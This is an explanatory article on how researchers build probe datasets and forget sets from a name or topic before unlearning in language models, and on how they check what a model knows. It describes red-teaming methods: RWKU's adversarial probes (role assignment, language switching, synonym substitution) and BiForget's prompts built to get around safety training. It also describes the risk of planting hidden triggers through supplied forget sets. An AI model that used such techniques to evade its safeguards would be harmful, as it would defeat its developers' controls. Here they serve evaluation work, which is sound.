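# Synthetic Probe Datasets for Finding Forbidden Words and Concepts in a Language Model Before Unlearning

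## What is a probe dataset, and why is one needed before unlearning?

A probe dataset is a collection of prompts that researchers use to find out what a language model will produce about a chosen subject. They build one before *unlearning*, the attempt to make an already trained model stop producing certain content. Whoever requests the removal can usually supply little more than a name or a topic, so engineers still need to find out which facts the model can state, in what words, and in answer to which questions. Each prompt, or probe, tests a small part of this. The model under test is the *target model*, and the person, work, topic or fact that it should stop producing is the *target*.

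### Training, and the reasons for undoing some of it

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training it receives a run of tokens and outputs a probability for every possible next one. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. Fine-tuning continues the procedure on a smaller set of chosen examples once the main training is over. The quantity that training lowers is the loss. For a question $q$ whose written answer consists of the tokens $w_1, w_2, \dots, w_n$ it is

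$$\text{loss} = -\big[\log P(w_1 \mid q) + \log P(w_2 \mid q, w_1) + \dots + \log P(w_n \mid q, w_1, \dots, w_{n-1})\big],$$

where each $P$ is the probability that the model, with its current weights, gives to a token after reading the question and the earlier part of the answer. The loss is small when the model gives the written answer a high probability.

This procedure leaves no record that an engineer could look up and delete. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, describe the weights as storing statistical relationships learned from the training data, in a different format from a database. Models often generate output from those relationships probabilistically, so a memorised passage may appear on one attempt and not on the next.

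The term "unlearning" goes back to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang, who imagined systems that could forget data and everything derived from them. Privacy law drove most of the early work, above all Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the "right to be forgotten". Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that machine learning researchers often read that article as covering trained models as well as stored data, a reading lawyers still dispute. Enforcement has been just as unsettled, as Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024 but the decision was set aside after a court challenge. Copyright is another motive, and Lemley and Cooper count more than one hundred pending lawsuits against generative AI. Developers also want to remove knowledge that would help someone build biological,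 chemical or cyber weapons, one of many uses of unlearning that Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) list in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*.

### The standard objective

Most methods that change the weights minimise some version of one expression. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey, give it in this form (with the notation slightly simplified):

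$$J(\vartheta) = \lambda_f L_f(\vartheta) + \lambda_r L_r(\vartheta) + \gamma\,\Omega(\vartheta,\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the original set of weights and $\vartheta$ is the set being adjusted. $L_f$ is the forget loss, computed on the *forget set*, the examples of what to suppress. In the simplest method, gradient ascent, $L_f$ is the ordinary training loss with a minus sign, so minimising it makes the forget-set text less probable. $L_r$ is the ordinary loss on a *retain set*, examples of what the model should still know. $\Omega$ is an optional penalty for moving far from the original weights. The three non-negative multipliers set how much each term counts.

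The retain loss is included because the negated loss has no lower bound. Gradient ascent can keep making the forget-set text less probable indefinitely, and because the model uses the same weights for every other subject, this damages its fluency and unrelated knowledge. Both losses require examples, and those for the forget loss are hard to find.

### Why the forget set is usually missing

In the classical definition, the forget set is a precisely specified part of the training data, and unlearning succeeds if the resulting model is indistinguishable, or nearly so, from one retrained without that part. This works well for a hospital that wants to withdraw forty known records. The definition cannot be applied to a request like "forget Stephen King", because nobody can identify all the records that would have to be removed.

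Developers seldom release their training corpora, even for open models. Access would solve only part of the problem. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), who introduced the Real-World Knowledge Unlearning benchmark in *RWKU*, note that a single fact may derive from many training texts, and compare finding them all to searching for a needle in a haystack. If some are missed, a model retrained without the others can still learn the fact. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier trained on shapes, from which someone removes two circles and a star. A model retrained without these three still recognises the removed circles, because many other circles remain in the data, but it gets the star wrong, since stars were rare. They call removing the influence of particular examples "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing the whole concept that the examples represent. King's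 authorship of *The Shining* is like the circles, because if his encyclopedia entry is deleted from the corpus, reviews, interviews and booksellers' catalogues will still teach it.

If a requester writes out the private text to be forgotten, they send it to one more party, who may mishandle it. This risk is known as secondary leakage. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Anchors to Supervision* that a forget set from outside is also hard for the provider to audit. A malicious requester could include other people's data, or text that plants a hidden trigger in the model.

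Even an honest and careful requester also can't see from outside what the model has memorized. In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when the requester guesses wrong. They used TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors whose details a model learns only through fine-tuning, so the experimenter controls exactly what it knows about them. For each of 20 authors, the researchers used fifteen questions: five whose answers the model had learned and the request covered, five it had learned but the request left out, and five it had never learned but the request included.

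They first ran gradient ascent on the learned and requested facts alone. After 60 steps, the average probability of the correct answer had fallen from 0.995 to 0.312 on those facts. It fell only to 0.624 on the omitted facts about the same authors, and to 0.658 on facts about different authors. The small difference between the last two suggests that the training damaged the model's knowledge generally, rather than that forgetting spread from one fact about a person to another.

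Adding the never-learned facts to the request did a different kind of harm. At step 36, the requested facts scored similarly with and without the addition (0.410 and 0.442), but the score for unrelated authors was 0.485 with it and 0.749 without. Kim and colleagues trace this to the gradients. One step of gradient ascent on a forget set $F$ changes the loss on another set $D$ by roughly $\eta\langle g_F, g_D\rangle$, the step size times the overlap between the two gradients. The gradients from facts the model never learned overlapped heavily with those from knowledge worth keeping. The demonstration is small, with five invented questions per group and one rather blunt method, and facts about a real celebrity are probably more entangled with each other than facts about a made-up novelist. Still, it gives a concrete reason to test what the model knows before deciding what to train against.

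### Only a name and a model

Jin and colleagues define the task around these obstacles. The engineer receives the target and the original model, but no forget or retain corpus. Their targets are 200 famous people, each with a brief description to avoid ambiguity, and their running example is "Forgetting Stephen King". Li and colleagues use the term "minimal anchor" for either a name alone ("Taylor Swift") or a sentence that identifies the person. Kim and colleagues call much the same situation "data-blind".

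As a remedy, Jin and colleagues proposed having the original model write texts about the target and using them as a *synthetic forget set*, meaning one written by a language model rather than taken from training documents. Questions can serve the same purpose more selectively.

A name leaves the scope of the request open, though. In *Position*, a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", Yoon, Jun and No (2026) observe that "forget Stephen King" might refer to his biography, his books, quotations from them, or discussion of the film adaptations. Jin and colleagues decided that, after unlearning, the model should be unable to answer who wrote *The Shining* but still able to answer who plays Jack Torrance in the film. The second fact is *neighbouring knowledge*, which is close to the target but meant to survive. Other boundaries would be defensible, and inspecting the model cannot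 settle which one is right. Yoon and colleagues see this as a reason to stop calling such requests unlearning, since they express a policy about outputs and don't specify a set of training data to remove. Their distinction seems sound, but most of the literature uses "unlearning" for both kinds of request.

### Real and ideal forget sets

Even a complete list of King documents would not be quite the right thing to train on. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Domains to Instances*, distinguish the real forget set, meaning the relevant texts that actually stand in the training corpus $\mathcal{D}$, from an ideal one:

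$$\mathcal{D}_f^{\text{ideal}} = \mathcal{D}_f^{\text{real}} \cup \{\,x' \notin \mathcal{D} \mid \exists x \in \mathcal{D}_f^{\text{real}},\; x' \sim x\,\}$$

The sign $\sim$ means "carries the same information as", so the ideal set contains every training text about the target and every possible rewording of those texts. The rewordings matter because a model can stop reproducing a sentence but still answer a paraphrase of it. TOFU's questions follow fixed templates, and models that had apparently forgotten the answers could still give them when the wording changed.

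The definition applies to two kinds of request. A domain-level request covers a whole subject, such as the *Harry Potter* universe, and its real forget set is every passage about that subject. An instance-level request covers one statement, such as "Ron is 16 years old", and its real forget set is every phrasing of that statement. "Forget Stephen King" is a domain-level request, but a short list of separate facts about him would be a series of instance-level requests.

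Nobody can write out an ideal forget set, and its boundary is also unclear. Xu and colleagues count logical entailments among the equivalents of the target. Yoon and colleagues give an example of the problem this creates. If the target is the fact that Paris is the capital of France, must the model also avoid stating that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France? A synthetic forget set approximates the ideal one, so its contents depend on how its makers answered such questions, perhaps without noticing.

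### Where the content is

The question of where a model keeps its knowledge of King has at least three meanings. It can ask which prompts bring the knowledge out, which words in an answer carry it, or which weights hold it. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Unlearning*, define a target partly by the queries that may elicit it and partly by a criterion for recognising it in an output, and they combine the two into a measure of remaining risk, in effect a weighted sum over prompts $x$ and answers $y$:

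$$\text{risk} = \sum_{x} \Pi_T(x) \sum_{y} M(y \mid x)\, h_T(x,y)$$

The distribution $\Pi_T$ describes the prompts that would ordinarily bring out the target and how often each one occurs. $M(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model, after unlearning, answers prompt $x$ with $y$. The criterion $h_T$ gives a score from 0 to 1 for the extent to which the answer contains the target. A stricter version replaces the average over ordinary prompts with the worst case over transformed ones, such as paraphrases.

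A probe dataset is a finite sample that stands in for $\Pi_T$. A *forbidden list* contains the names, words and phrases whose appearance in an answer counts as failure to forget, and it is a rough substitute for $h_T$. Either can fail independently of the other. The probes may omit the only question that would draw out the knowledge, and the list may miss an answer such as "the man from Maine who wrote about the clown", which identifies King without naming him. The probes' *coverage* is the share of the model's knowledge about the target that they bring out.

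The formula does not use the model's weights, so engineers can estimate the risk from text alone, through the same interface as any user. The estimate does not show where in the network the knowledge sits, which is the third sense of location. Bogen and colleagues say there is no way to cleanly identify and delete a specific piece of information in a model's parameters.

A probe here is a prompt, and its result is whatever the model writes back. In research on the internals of neural networks, "probe" usually means a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. Such a classifier tests whether information can be read from inside the network, even if the model never writes it.

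### Suppression and removal

This limits what a probe can establish. *Suppression* means that the model no longer outputs the content, whether or not its weights still hold it. *Removal* means that no one can recover the content from the weights. One correct answer about King shows that the content has been neither suppressed nor removed. A thousand refusals are evidence of suppression on those prompts, but someone might still be able to recover the content from the weights.

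Bogen and colleagues, whose critique of the field centres on this distinction, use "removal" more narrowly to mean taking out the effect of particular training data, typically by retraining without them. Even this guarantees little about outputs, because models generalise beyond their training examples. A model trained on no copyrighted image of Spiderman may still draw something very like Spiderman. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an intermediate condition between removal and suppression, in which the internal traces are weaker but partial recovery may still be possible, and classes most gradient-based methods as suppression. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) conjectures that existing methods in general suppress the output but leave the knowledge in the hidden representations.

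Recent results lend this worry some support. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Microsoft Research, 2026) describes a controlled study in which standard tests could suggest successful forgetting, but changed questions and strategic prompts suggested otherwise. Yoon and colleagues accordingly classify RWKU, which has no retrained model to compare against, as a measure of how robust the suppression is. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) presents PURGE, a method that trains a model to avoid forbidden words, and acknowledges that it may have erased the knowledge or only made it difficult to retrieve.

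### From a name to a changed model

Suppose the request is "forget Stephen King". An engineer writes questions about King, puts them to the target model and records the answers. The engineer then makes a forbidden list of the names, titles and phrases in the answers that identify King, and fine-tunes the model towards answers that contain nothing on the list. Finally, the engineer tests the changed model on questions that were not among the probes, and on related questions, such as who plays Jack Torrance.

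## How are probing prompts generated from a name or a topic?

An engineer could write a few dozen questions about Stephen King by hand, but for 200 people, or a subject as broad as biosecurity, researchers leave the writing to a language model, the *generator*. In some methods the generator is a stronger outside model that works from an encyclopedia or a database, and in others it is the target model itself, given little more than the name. Some generators write questions, which the engineer then puts to the target model, while others write prose that goes straight into a forget set without any test of what the target model can say.

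### Questions from an encyclopedia page

Jin and colleagues built RWKU around people whom almost any language model would know. From a public ranking of the most famous people of all time, they kept the 200 whose Wikipedia pages had the most views. Three open models reproduced passages from these pages better than passages from little-read Wikipedia pages, pages too recent for their training, or a sample of ordinary web text. Using famous people makes the test dependable because the model has something to forget, but people who ask for removal will often be much less well known.

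For each person, the researchers gave GPT-4 passages from the Wikipedia page and a worked example about King, and asked it for question-answer pairs. They told it to write unambiguous questions, each with a single correct answer no longer than a short phrase, and to avoid open-ended questions and requests for lists. GPT-4 wrote more pairs than the benchmark needed. The researchers kept those that LLaMA 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, answered correctly, then checked the format of the remaining pairs by hand.

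A program can score short answers, but they also limit what the probes can detect. A model may be able to retell the plot of *It* or imitate King's prose, and a question with a three-word answer would reveal neither ability.

The result is 13,131 probes, about 66 for each person.

| Type | Number | What GPT-4 does | Sample, with the expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill-in-the-blank | 3,268 | Takes a sentence from the page and blanks out one fact | "Stephen King's debut novel, titled ___, established him in the horror genre." (*Carrie*) |
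| Question | 2,879 | Rewords a fact as a plain question | "What pseudonym has Stephen King published under?" (Richard Bachman) |
| Adversarial | 6,984 | Words the question so that a model is more likely to answer despite unlearning | "What nom de plume did the mastermind behind 'The Stand' occasionally use?" (Richard Bachman) |

The adversarial probes use nine techniques. GPT-4 may add an instruction before the question or an encouraging phrase after it, assign the model a role such as historian, or offer several answers to choose from. It may provide background or another question about the same person, along with its answer. It may also replace names with synonyms, switch to another language, or reverse the question so that the target becomes the answer.

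The total overstates how many separate facts the probes cover. Jin and colleagues publish thirteen sample questions about King, six plain and seven adversarial, and four have Richard Bachman as the answer. The hand check also missed some mistakes. A reversed question should have the target as its answer, but one sample question is who wrote *Lord of the Flies*, an early influence on King, and its listed answer is William Golding. A model that had forgotten everything about King and nothing else would answer correctly, and the benchmark would count this as a failure to forget.

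Another 11,379 probes test neighbouring knowledge. The researchers followed the links on each person's Wikipedia page, chose related subjects by popularity and with GPT-4's help, and had GPT-4 write questions about those subjects that did not involve the target. For King, one probe asks who directed the film *The Shawshank Redemption*. The boundary is sometimes unclear here too. Another probe names the film and asks for the missing word in the title of the novella it is based on, "Rita Hayworth and ___ Redemption". King wrote the novella, so a model that had successfully unlearned him might fail this probe, although any model could copy the answer from the question.

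### Questions from a database of facts

*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) gives the generator less freedom by supplying it with facts from knowledge graphs, databases that store each fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as (Einstein, won, Nobel Prize). Facts about geography, films and people's lives come from Wikidata, a sister project of Wikipedia. Everyday associations, such as what an object is used for, come from ConceptNet. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, turned each triplet into questions and fill-in-the-blank sentences.

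The plan calls for eight probes per fact in each of these two formats. One asks directly ("Which prize did Einstein win?") and two rephrase the question ("What award was Einstein honored with?"). An inverse probe gives the object and asks for the subject. Two require the model to combine two linked facts, and one requires it to combine three. The last asks about something the model should retain after unlearning.

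The inverse form is useful because unlearning often lowers the probability of particular words after a particular prompt. A model that no longer mentions the Nobel Prize when asked about Einstein may still name Einstein when asked about the prize.

Linked, or multi-hop, probes test whether the model can still use a fact it no longer states. Suppose the target fact is that Stanley Kubrick directed *The Shining*. To work out which country the film's director came from, a model has to connect the film to Kubrick and Kubrick to the United States. A correct answer suggests that the model still connects the film to Kubrick, although it may have guessed that a well-known film had an American director.

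Such chains need relations with one right answer. Most of the Wikidata relations qualify, but ConceptNet has relations like "used for", and many things can be used for cutting. This makes chains and inversions built from ConceptNet unreliable, so Dahal and colleagues report their main inverse and multi-hop results on Wikidata alone.

They also discarded ambiguous probes, probes whose answer appeared in the question, and probes that the models could not answer before unlearning. This left 1,034 questions and 832 fill-in-the-blank sentences. Three-hop probes test the most indirect routes to a fact. The plan has as many of them as direct probes, but only 63 three-hop questions remain, the fewest of any type, compared with 180 direct questions. This is probably because models with seven or eight billion weights fail many three-hop questions even before unlearning.

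GONE and RWKU also suit different unlearning requests. If the target is Einstein's Nobel Prize, Dahal and colleagues treat his connection with Germany as a fact to retain, after checking that no short chain of other facts leads from Germany to the prize. In RWKU the target is the whole person, so Einstein's birthplace would be a fact to forget. An engineer who used either dataset for the wrong kind of request would score a correct result as an error.

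### Text about a whole topic

No single encyclopedia page or short list of triplets covers a topic such as biosecurity. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) start with only the topic's name and have GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, write a kind of textbook about it. The model first names ten subdomains. For each one, it drafts 20 bullet points at each of four reading levels (elementary school, high school, undergraduate and PhD), 800 in all, and then writes five chapters on every point. The researchers keep the 20,000 longest sentences from these 4,000 chapters. They use the same procedure for cybersecurity and the Harry Potter novels.

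The text this procedure produces reflects what GPT-4o-mini can write about the topic. Strictly speaking, it contains no probes, because the procedure never queries the target model. But an engineer could use the same outline of subdomains and reading levels to generate questions, so whether the outline helps is relevant to probing.

It does bring in some material of doubtful relevance. One published sample from the biosecurity set, apparently meant for young readers, explains that tea is a big part of daily life in many Asian cultures. Such passages may be uncommon. Zhu and colleagues had two large models compare 5,000 textbook samples with samples from rival forget sets, and the models usually judged the textbook samples closer to the topic. The exceptions were in cybersecurity, where one model preferred both the expert-made set and a simpler synthetic set, a list of key facts that GPT-4o-mini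 wrote from the keyword.

The purpose of the outline is to make the text more varied, and the researchers tested this by removing its steps one after another. They measured variety with Self-BLEU. BLEU is a score from machine translation that is high when a text shares many short word sequences with a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU takes each text in a collection and uses the others as references, so a very repetitive collection scores close to 1. For the effect on unlearning, they computed a utility score:

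$$U = -0.5\,S_f + 0.5\,S_r$$

Here $S_f$ is the percentage change in accuracy on a multiple-choice test about the target topic, and $S_r$ is the average percentage change on three general tests. If accuracy on the topic falls by 54% and general accuracy by 9%, $U$ is 22.5. The scores below are averages over two target models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and three unlearning methods.

| Topic | Steps in use | Self-BLEU | Utility $U$ |
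|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | All | 0.758 | 17.83 |
| Biosecurity | No bullet points | 0.880 | 13.50 |
| Biosecurity | No bullet points or reading levels | 0.899 | 12.71 |
| Biosecurity | Chapters only | 0.930 | 14.17 |
| Cybersecurity | All | 0.811 | 17.33 |
| Cybersecurity | No bullet points | 0.880 | 17.38 |
| Cybersecurity | No bullet points or reading levels | 0.903 | 17.80 |
| Cybersecurity | Chapters only | 0.930 | 16.93 |
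| Harry Potter | All | 0.778 | 28.05 |
| Harry Potter | Chapters only | 0.913 | 21.67 |

Each removal made the text more repetitive, but the effect on unlearning depended on the topic. For Harry Potter, the full outline did better in all six combinations of model and method, though by less than a tenth of a point in one of them. For cybersecurity, the full outline made practically no difference.

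In biosecurity, the effect of the outline varied by method. With RMU, which disrupts the model's internal representation of forget-set text, both models scored higher on the text with no outline (26.77 against 22.41 for Mistral, and 20.29 against 15.54 for Llama 3). The average score was still 3.7 points higher with the full outline, largely because Llama 3 scored 21.39 with the outline and 5.00 without it under a method called representation rerouting. Excluding that combination shrinks the advantage to 1.1 points.

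Zhu and colleagues suggest that greater diversity may improve unlearning. The Harry Potter results are consistent with this, but they do not show that diversity caused the gain. Using an outline changes both how often the wording repeats and which parts of the subject the text covers, and the change in coverage alone could explain the gain.

### Asking the target model to write

Text from GPT-4o-mini may include facts that the target model never learned and omit facts that it did learn. An alternative is to generate the text with the target model itself.

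Jin and colleagues reserved their 13,131 probes for testing and used simple prompts to have the target model write separate training material. They told the model that it knew King very well and asked for a short biography. They then got counterfactual descriptions by telling it that it did not know him at all and asking it to make up a biography. Preference training can then push the model from the factual version towards the invented one. They also had the model write questions about King from its existing knowledge, and paired each question with a stock refusal such as "I'm not sure".

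The published samples contain factual errors and repetition. One of the "factual" biographies dates *Carrie* to 1973 and one of the questions dates it to 1977, but the novel was published in 1974. Another question places the haunted hotel of *The Shining* in Maine, although the novel is set in Colorado. Three of the six sample questions ask for the Maine town where King sets his stories. These factual errors need not ruin a forget set, since a false sentence about King is still something the model would say about him. They matter more if the text is used as a record of facts.

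Xu and colleagues developed a more systematic procedure, called BiForget, along with their definition of the ideal forget set. For a topic such as Harry Potter, the target model first lists "seeds", such as characters, objects and concepts like the Horcruxes. The researchers insert each seed into fixed templates, for example "What is the significance of {point} in the context of {domain}?", and record the answers. GPT-5 wrote the templates once in advance, but the target model generates all the content. The researchers repeat the sampling at four temperatures, which control how random the choice of words is, and discard answers that a classifier labels off-topic.

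They stop when new answers no longer add variety. An encoder called SimCSE turns each answer into a vector $h_i$ that represents its meaning, and for $n$ answers the researchers compute the average distance between pairs:

$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-\cos(h_i,h_j)\big)$$

Two answers with nearly the same meaning have vectors that point in nearly the same direction, so their cosine is close to 1 and the pair adds almost nothing to the sum. Sampling stops once $D$ changes by less than 0.001 between two checks.

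This rule saves computation, but it cannot show that the prompts have drawn out everything the model can produce. If the seeds produce only answers about Voldemort and the Horcruxes, $D$ settles at the average distance between two such answers, even if many minor characters have never come up. The change between checks also shrinks because each new batch is a smaller share of the total. A flat curve means that these seeds and templates have begun to produce answers similar to the earlier ones.

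The next stage therefore tries to reach content that ordinary questions miss. The researchers collect 1,000 responses to prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They also have the model write up to 1,000 question-and-answer pairs and keep only those it has probably memorised. They identify these using Min-k%, a score based on the likelihood of the least probable fifth of the tokens in a text. Text from the training data tends to contain few tokens to which the model gives a very low probability, so even this fifth scores fairly high.

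It is unclear how much real knowledge this stage adds. The published responses to the tougher prompts are largely invented. The one for Harry Potter is a new scene in which Harry bargains with a character from the prompt, and the one for biosecurity contains no facts about biosecurity. The likelihood filter is partly circular, because the model scores text it has just written, and it mostly writes text to which it assigns a high probability. Still, Xu and colleagues found that leaving out either the tougher prompts or the filter made the unlearned model more vulnerable to a test meant to identify which texts were in its training data.

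For Harry Potter, the whole procedure took about five hours on one H100 chip and produced 4,122 chunks of 128 tokens, compared with 20,806 for the textbook set. Xu and colleagues also report that their text was far more relevant. They measure relevance on a map of text embeddings, as the distance between the topic's name and the centre of the samples nearest to it, so a shorter distance means more relevant text. BiForget scored 14.94 and the textbook set 48.11. But the Harry Potter books scored 36.44, though they are presumably at least as relevant as any generated text. Repeating the name seems to improve the score. BiForget's published sample contains three consecutive versions of the statement that Voldemort leads the Death Eaters, and each includes the words "Harry Potter".

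When the request covers a single statement instead of a topic, BiForget needs no seeds. The target model rewrites the statement from other perspectives and in other styles. On TOFU, the rewrites raised the semantic variety of the smallest forget set from 0.435 to 0.547, but gains were smaller on the larger sets.

### Triplets from the target model

Another option is to request facts as knowledge-graph triplets. Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets*, prompt the target model for triplets about a name, such as (Harry Potter, defeat, Voldemort). They then use a saved copy of the original model to check whether each triplet is valid. They turn the accepted triplets into sentences and split them after the name, so that training can lower the probability of "defeated Voldemort" as a continuation of "Harry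 Potter". They also collect ordinary descriptive sentences about the target once, before training starts.

In every round of unlearning, the partly changed model generates a new batch of triplets, so facts that earlier batches missed can still turn up. When the target was Jesus Christ, the first triplets covered Christianity, Bethlehem and the Sermon on the Mount, and later ones covered more peripheral matters. Yamashita and colleagues suggest that this shift could help decide when to stop unlearning, because a model that produces only marginal facts may have little left to suppress. The idea is attractive, but they illustrate it with only one person.

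GPT-4 judged 35 of the 37 triplets about Jesus to be correct, which is unusually high. Over all targets, the share was 68.6% for Mistral 7B and 54.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, even though the original model had approved the triplets. A small model's approval of its own statements is therefore poor evidence that they are true. Some of the errors may come from later rounds, when unlearning has already damaged the model that writes the triplets, but the original model's check should have caught those. When GPT-4o did the checking instead of the original model, the share rose to about 96%, though the true figure could be a little lower because GPT-4 and GPT-4o probably make some of the same mistakes.

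### Outside generator or target model?

An outside generator can write only about what it has learned or can look up. RWKU needs a Wikipedia page for every person and GONE needs database entries, and most private individuals have neither. The same problem arises when a company fine-tunes a model on its own records, because a commercial generator has had no access to them. Sending the name to another provider also risks secondary leakage.

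Another problem is that GPT-4o-mini may write about pathogens that a smaller target model has never learned about. The TOFU experiment by Kim and colleagues showed that training against never-learned facts can damage knowledge worth keeping. RWKU and GONE reduce this risk by dropping questions that the target model cannot answer, but the textbook method does not.

Xu and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for self-generation. Let $p_f$ be the distribution of the real training texts about the target, and $q$ the distribution of the synthetic texts. Write $g_f$ and $g(q)$ for the average gradients that the two kinds of text produce. If similar texts always produce similar gradients, then

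$$\lVert g(q) - g_f \rVert \le L\,W_1(q, p_f).$$

$W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least average change needed to turn texts from one distribution into texts from the other, and $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change from text to text. Because the target model was trained on the real texts, Xu and colleagues assume that its output is closer to them than an outside model's output is. They conclude that self-generated text gives a more accurate gradient.

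The conclusion does not follow, because the inequality only sets a ceiling on the error, and a lower ceiling does not guarantee a lower error. If the ceilings were 3 for the target model and 5 for an outside generator, the actual errors could still be 3 and 1. Much of the dispute is also about whether the assumption about distance holds. A chat model's summary of *Harry Potter* may resemble another chat model's summary more than it resembles the novel.

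The BiForget experiment gives modest support for generating the text with the target model itself. With the procedure held constant, the target model's Harry Potter text had a distance of 14.94 from the topic, compared with 18.01 for text from Llama 3 8B and 19.74 for text from Qwen2.5 14B. The target model's lead over Llama 3 is about the same size as the standard deviation of its own result across random seeds, which was 2.76. All three sets were much closer to the topic than the textbook was, which suggests that the choice of procedure affected this distance more than the choice of generator did.

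Zhu and colleagues made a more direct comparison. They had GPT-4o-mini, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B each write textbooks using the full procedure, then used every textbook for unlearning in both Mistral and Llama. The table gives the utility scores for representation rerouting, the only unlearning method they tried in this comparison.

| Target model and topic | Text by GPT-4o-mini | Text by Mistral | Text by Llama 3 |
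|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, biosecurity | 21.52 | 28.95 | 12.68 |
| Llama 3, biosecurity | 21.39 | 18.07 | 12.68 |
| Mistral, Harry Potter | 32.62 | 32.36 | 32.33 |
| Llama 3, Harry Potter | 33.41 | 34.06 | 33.95 |

For Harry Potter, the choice of generator hardly mattered. For biosecurity, Mistral did best with its own text, but Llama 3's text was the least effective of the three for both targets, so matching the generator to the target was not decisive. A lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain why Llama 3's text was less effective, since the model scored slightly higher than Mistral on the biosecurity test before unlearning (71.0% against 67.5%). Llama 3 may write more guardedly about dangerous subjects, but that is a guess.

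In other cases, a lack of knowledge probably does limit self-generation. Before unlearning, the Llama 3 model that Xu and colleagues used answered 71% of the biosecurity questions correctly but only 47% of the cybersecurity questions. Its cybersecurity text was much further from the topic than the expert-made set (49.37 against 9.00), which they attribute to the model's weaker knowledge of the subject. The GPT-4o-mini textbook was even further away, at 63.43, so using an outside generator does not necessarily solve the problem. Weak knowledge is still a particular problem for methods that depend on recall, because a model may pick the right answer from a list but never generate it on its own.

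A mixture of the two approaches looks more promising than either alone. Yamashita and colleagues measured coverage as the share of the facts known to the original model that appeared among its triplets. When they asked the model for any facts about the target, coverage was 38.0% for Mistral and 42.6% for Llama 3.1. Coverage rose to 88.0% and 87.1% when they gave the model a list of relations, such as place of birth and occupation, and had it complete a triplet for each one. The content still came entirely from the model, but the outside list led it to include facts it would otherwise have left out.

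These figures are probably optimistic for other uses, because the model received much the same categories that the test would cover. Both the relations and the wording of the test questions came from PARAREL, an existing dataset of factual relations with several phrasings for each. Many subjects have no such list, and even for a person, the list covers only certain kinds of knowledge. Asking for King's birthplace and occupation will not bring out the plots of his novels or sentences from them.

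## How do the model's answers become a list of forbidden words?

After running the probes, the engineer has a file of questions and answers about the target. Some answers reflect what the model learned in training, but others are guesses or refusals. Turning all of them into forbidden words would mean training against facts the model never learned, which damaged other knowledge in the TOFU experiment. The engineer therefore has to find out which answers show real knowledge and pick words only from those.

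### Checking what the model knows

The simplest check compares the model's answer with a known correct one, as Jin and colleagues did with Llama 3 8B when they filtered RWKU's questions. This suits short facts, such as King's pen name, but one correct answer can be luck. A model that picks at random among three options will pass about a third of the multiple-choice probes. A model that passes once may also fail the next time. The chat version of Llama 3 8B scored only 76.4% on RWKU's plain questions before any unlearning, although every question had passed the filter. The score is ROUGE-L recall, the share of the expected answer's words that appear in the same order in the model's answer. Differences in prompting, or between versions of the model, may explain the gap.

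A passage from a novel needs another kind of check, because the question is whether the model can reproduce a long run of words. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, take a passage $z$ of 100 tokens and give the model the first 50. They then calculate the probability that it will generate the other 50 exactly:

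$$p_z = \prod_{t=51}^{100} P(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of the correct next token, given all the correct tokens before it. A single pass through the model gives all fifty factors, which avoids generating thousands of continuations and counting the matches. The calculation uses the same sampling rule the model would use to generate text, which here means choosing from the 40 most likely tokens at each step. If a correct token falls outside those 40, the product is zero.

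Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extractable if $p_z$ is at least 0.001, or about one success in a thousand attempts. Suppose that the model gives every one of the fifty tokens the same probability:

$$0.90^{50} \approx 0.0052 \qquad\qquad 0.87^{50} \approx 0.00095$$

The break-even probability per token is $0.001^{1/50}$, or about 0.871, so the passage passes comfortably at 0.90 and just fails at 0.87. The one-in-a-thousand threshold is stricter than it may sound, because a model rarely predicts fifty tokens in a row this well unless it has memorised them. At 0.5 per token, which is still a good guess, the probability of the whole passage is less than one in a quadrillion.

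The measure is strict about exact wording. If 49 tokens have a probability of 0.95 and one has 0.01, the product is about 0.0008, and the passage fails even though the model predicts nearly all of it correctly. The threshold also makes sense only for long passages. A two-token answer would pass if each token had a probability of just over 0.03, so a poor guess could count as knowledge.

Cooper and colleagues cover a whole book by moving the window forward ten characters at a time, which gives about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. This produces a map of the parts of the book that the model can reproduce. An engineer could use this kind of map to decide which sentences of *The Shining* belong in a forget set. However, the method requires the original text and access to token probabilities, and they applied it to models that continue a text, not to chatbots.

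Min-k%, the score that BiForget uses to pick out probably memorised text, summarises the same token probabilities differently:

$$\text{Min-}k\%(x) = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{x_i \in E} \log P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Here $E$ contains the $k$ per cent of tokens in text $x$ that the model finds least likely. In a ten-token sentence with $k = 20$, that is two tokens. If their probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2, the score is −1.41, and if they are 0.02 and 0.01, it is −4.26. A higher score suggests that the text was in the training data.

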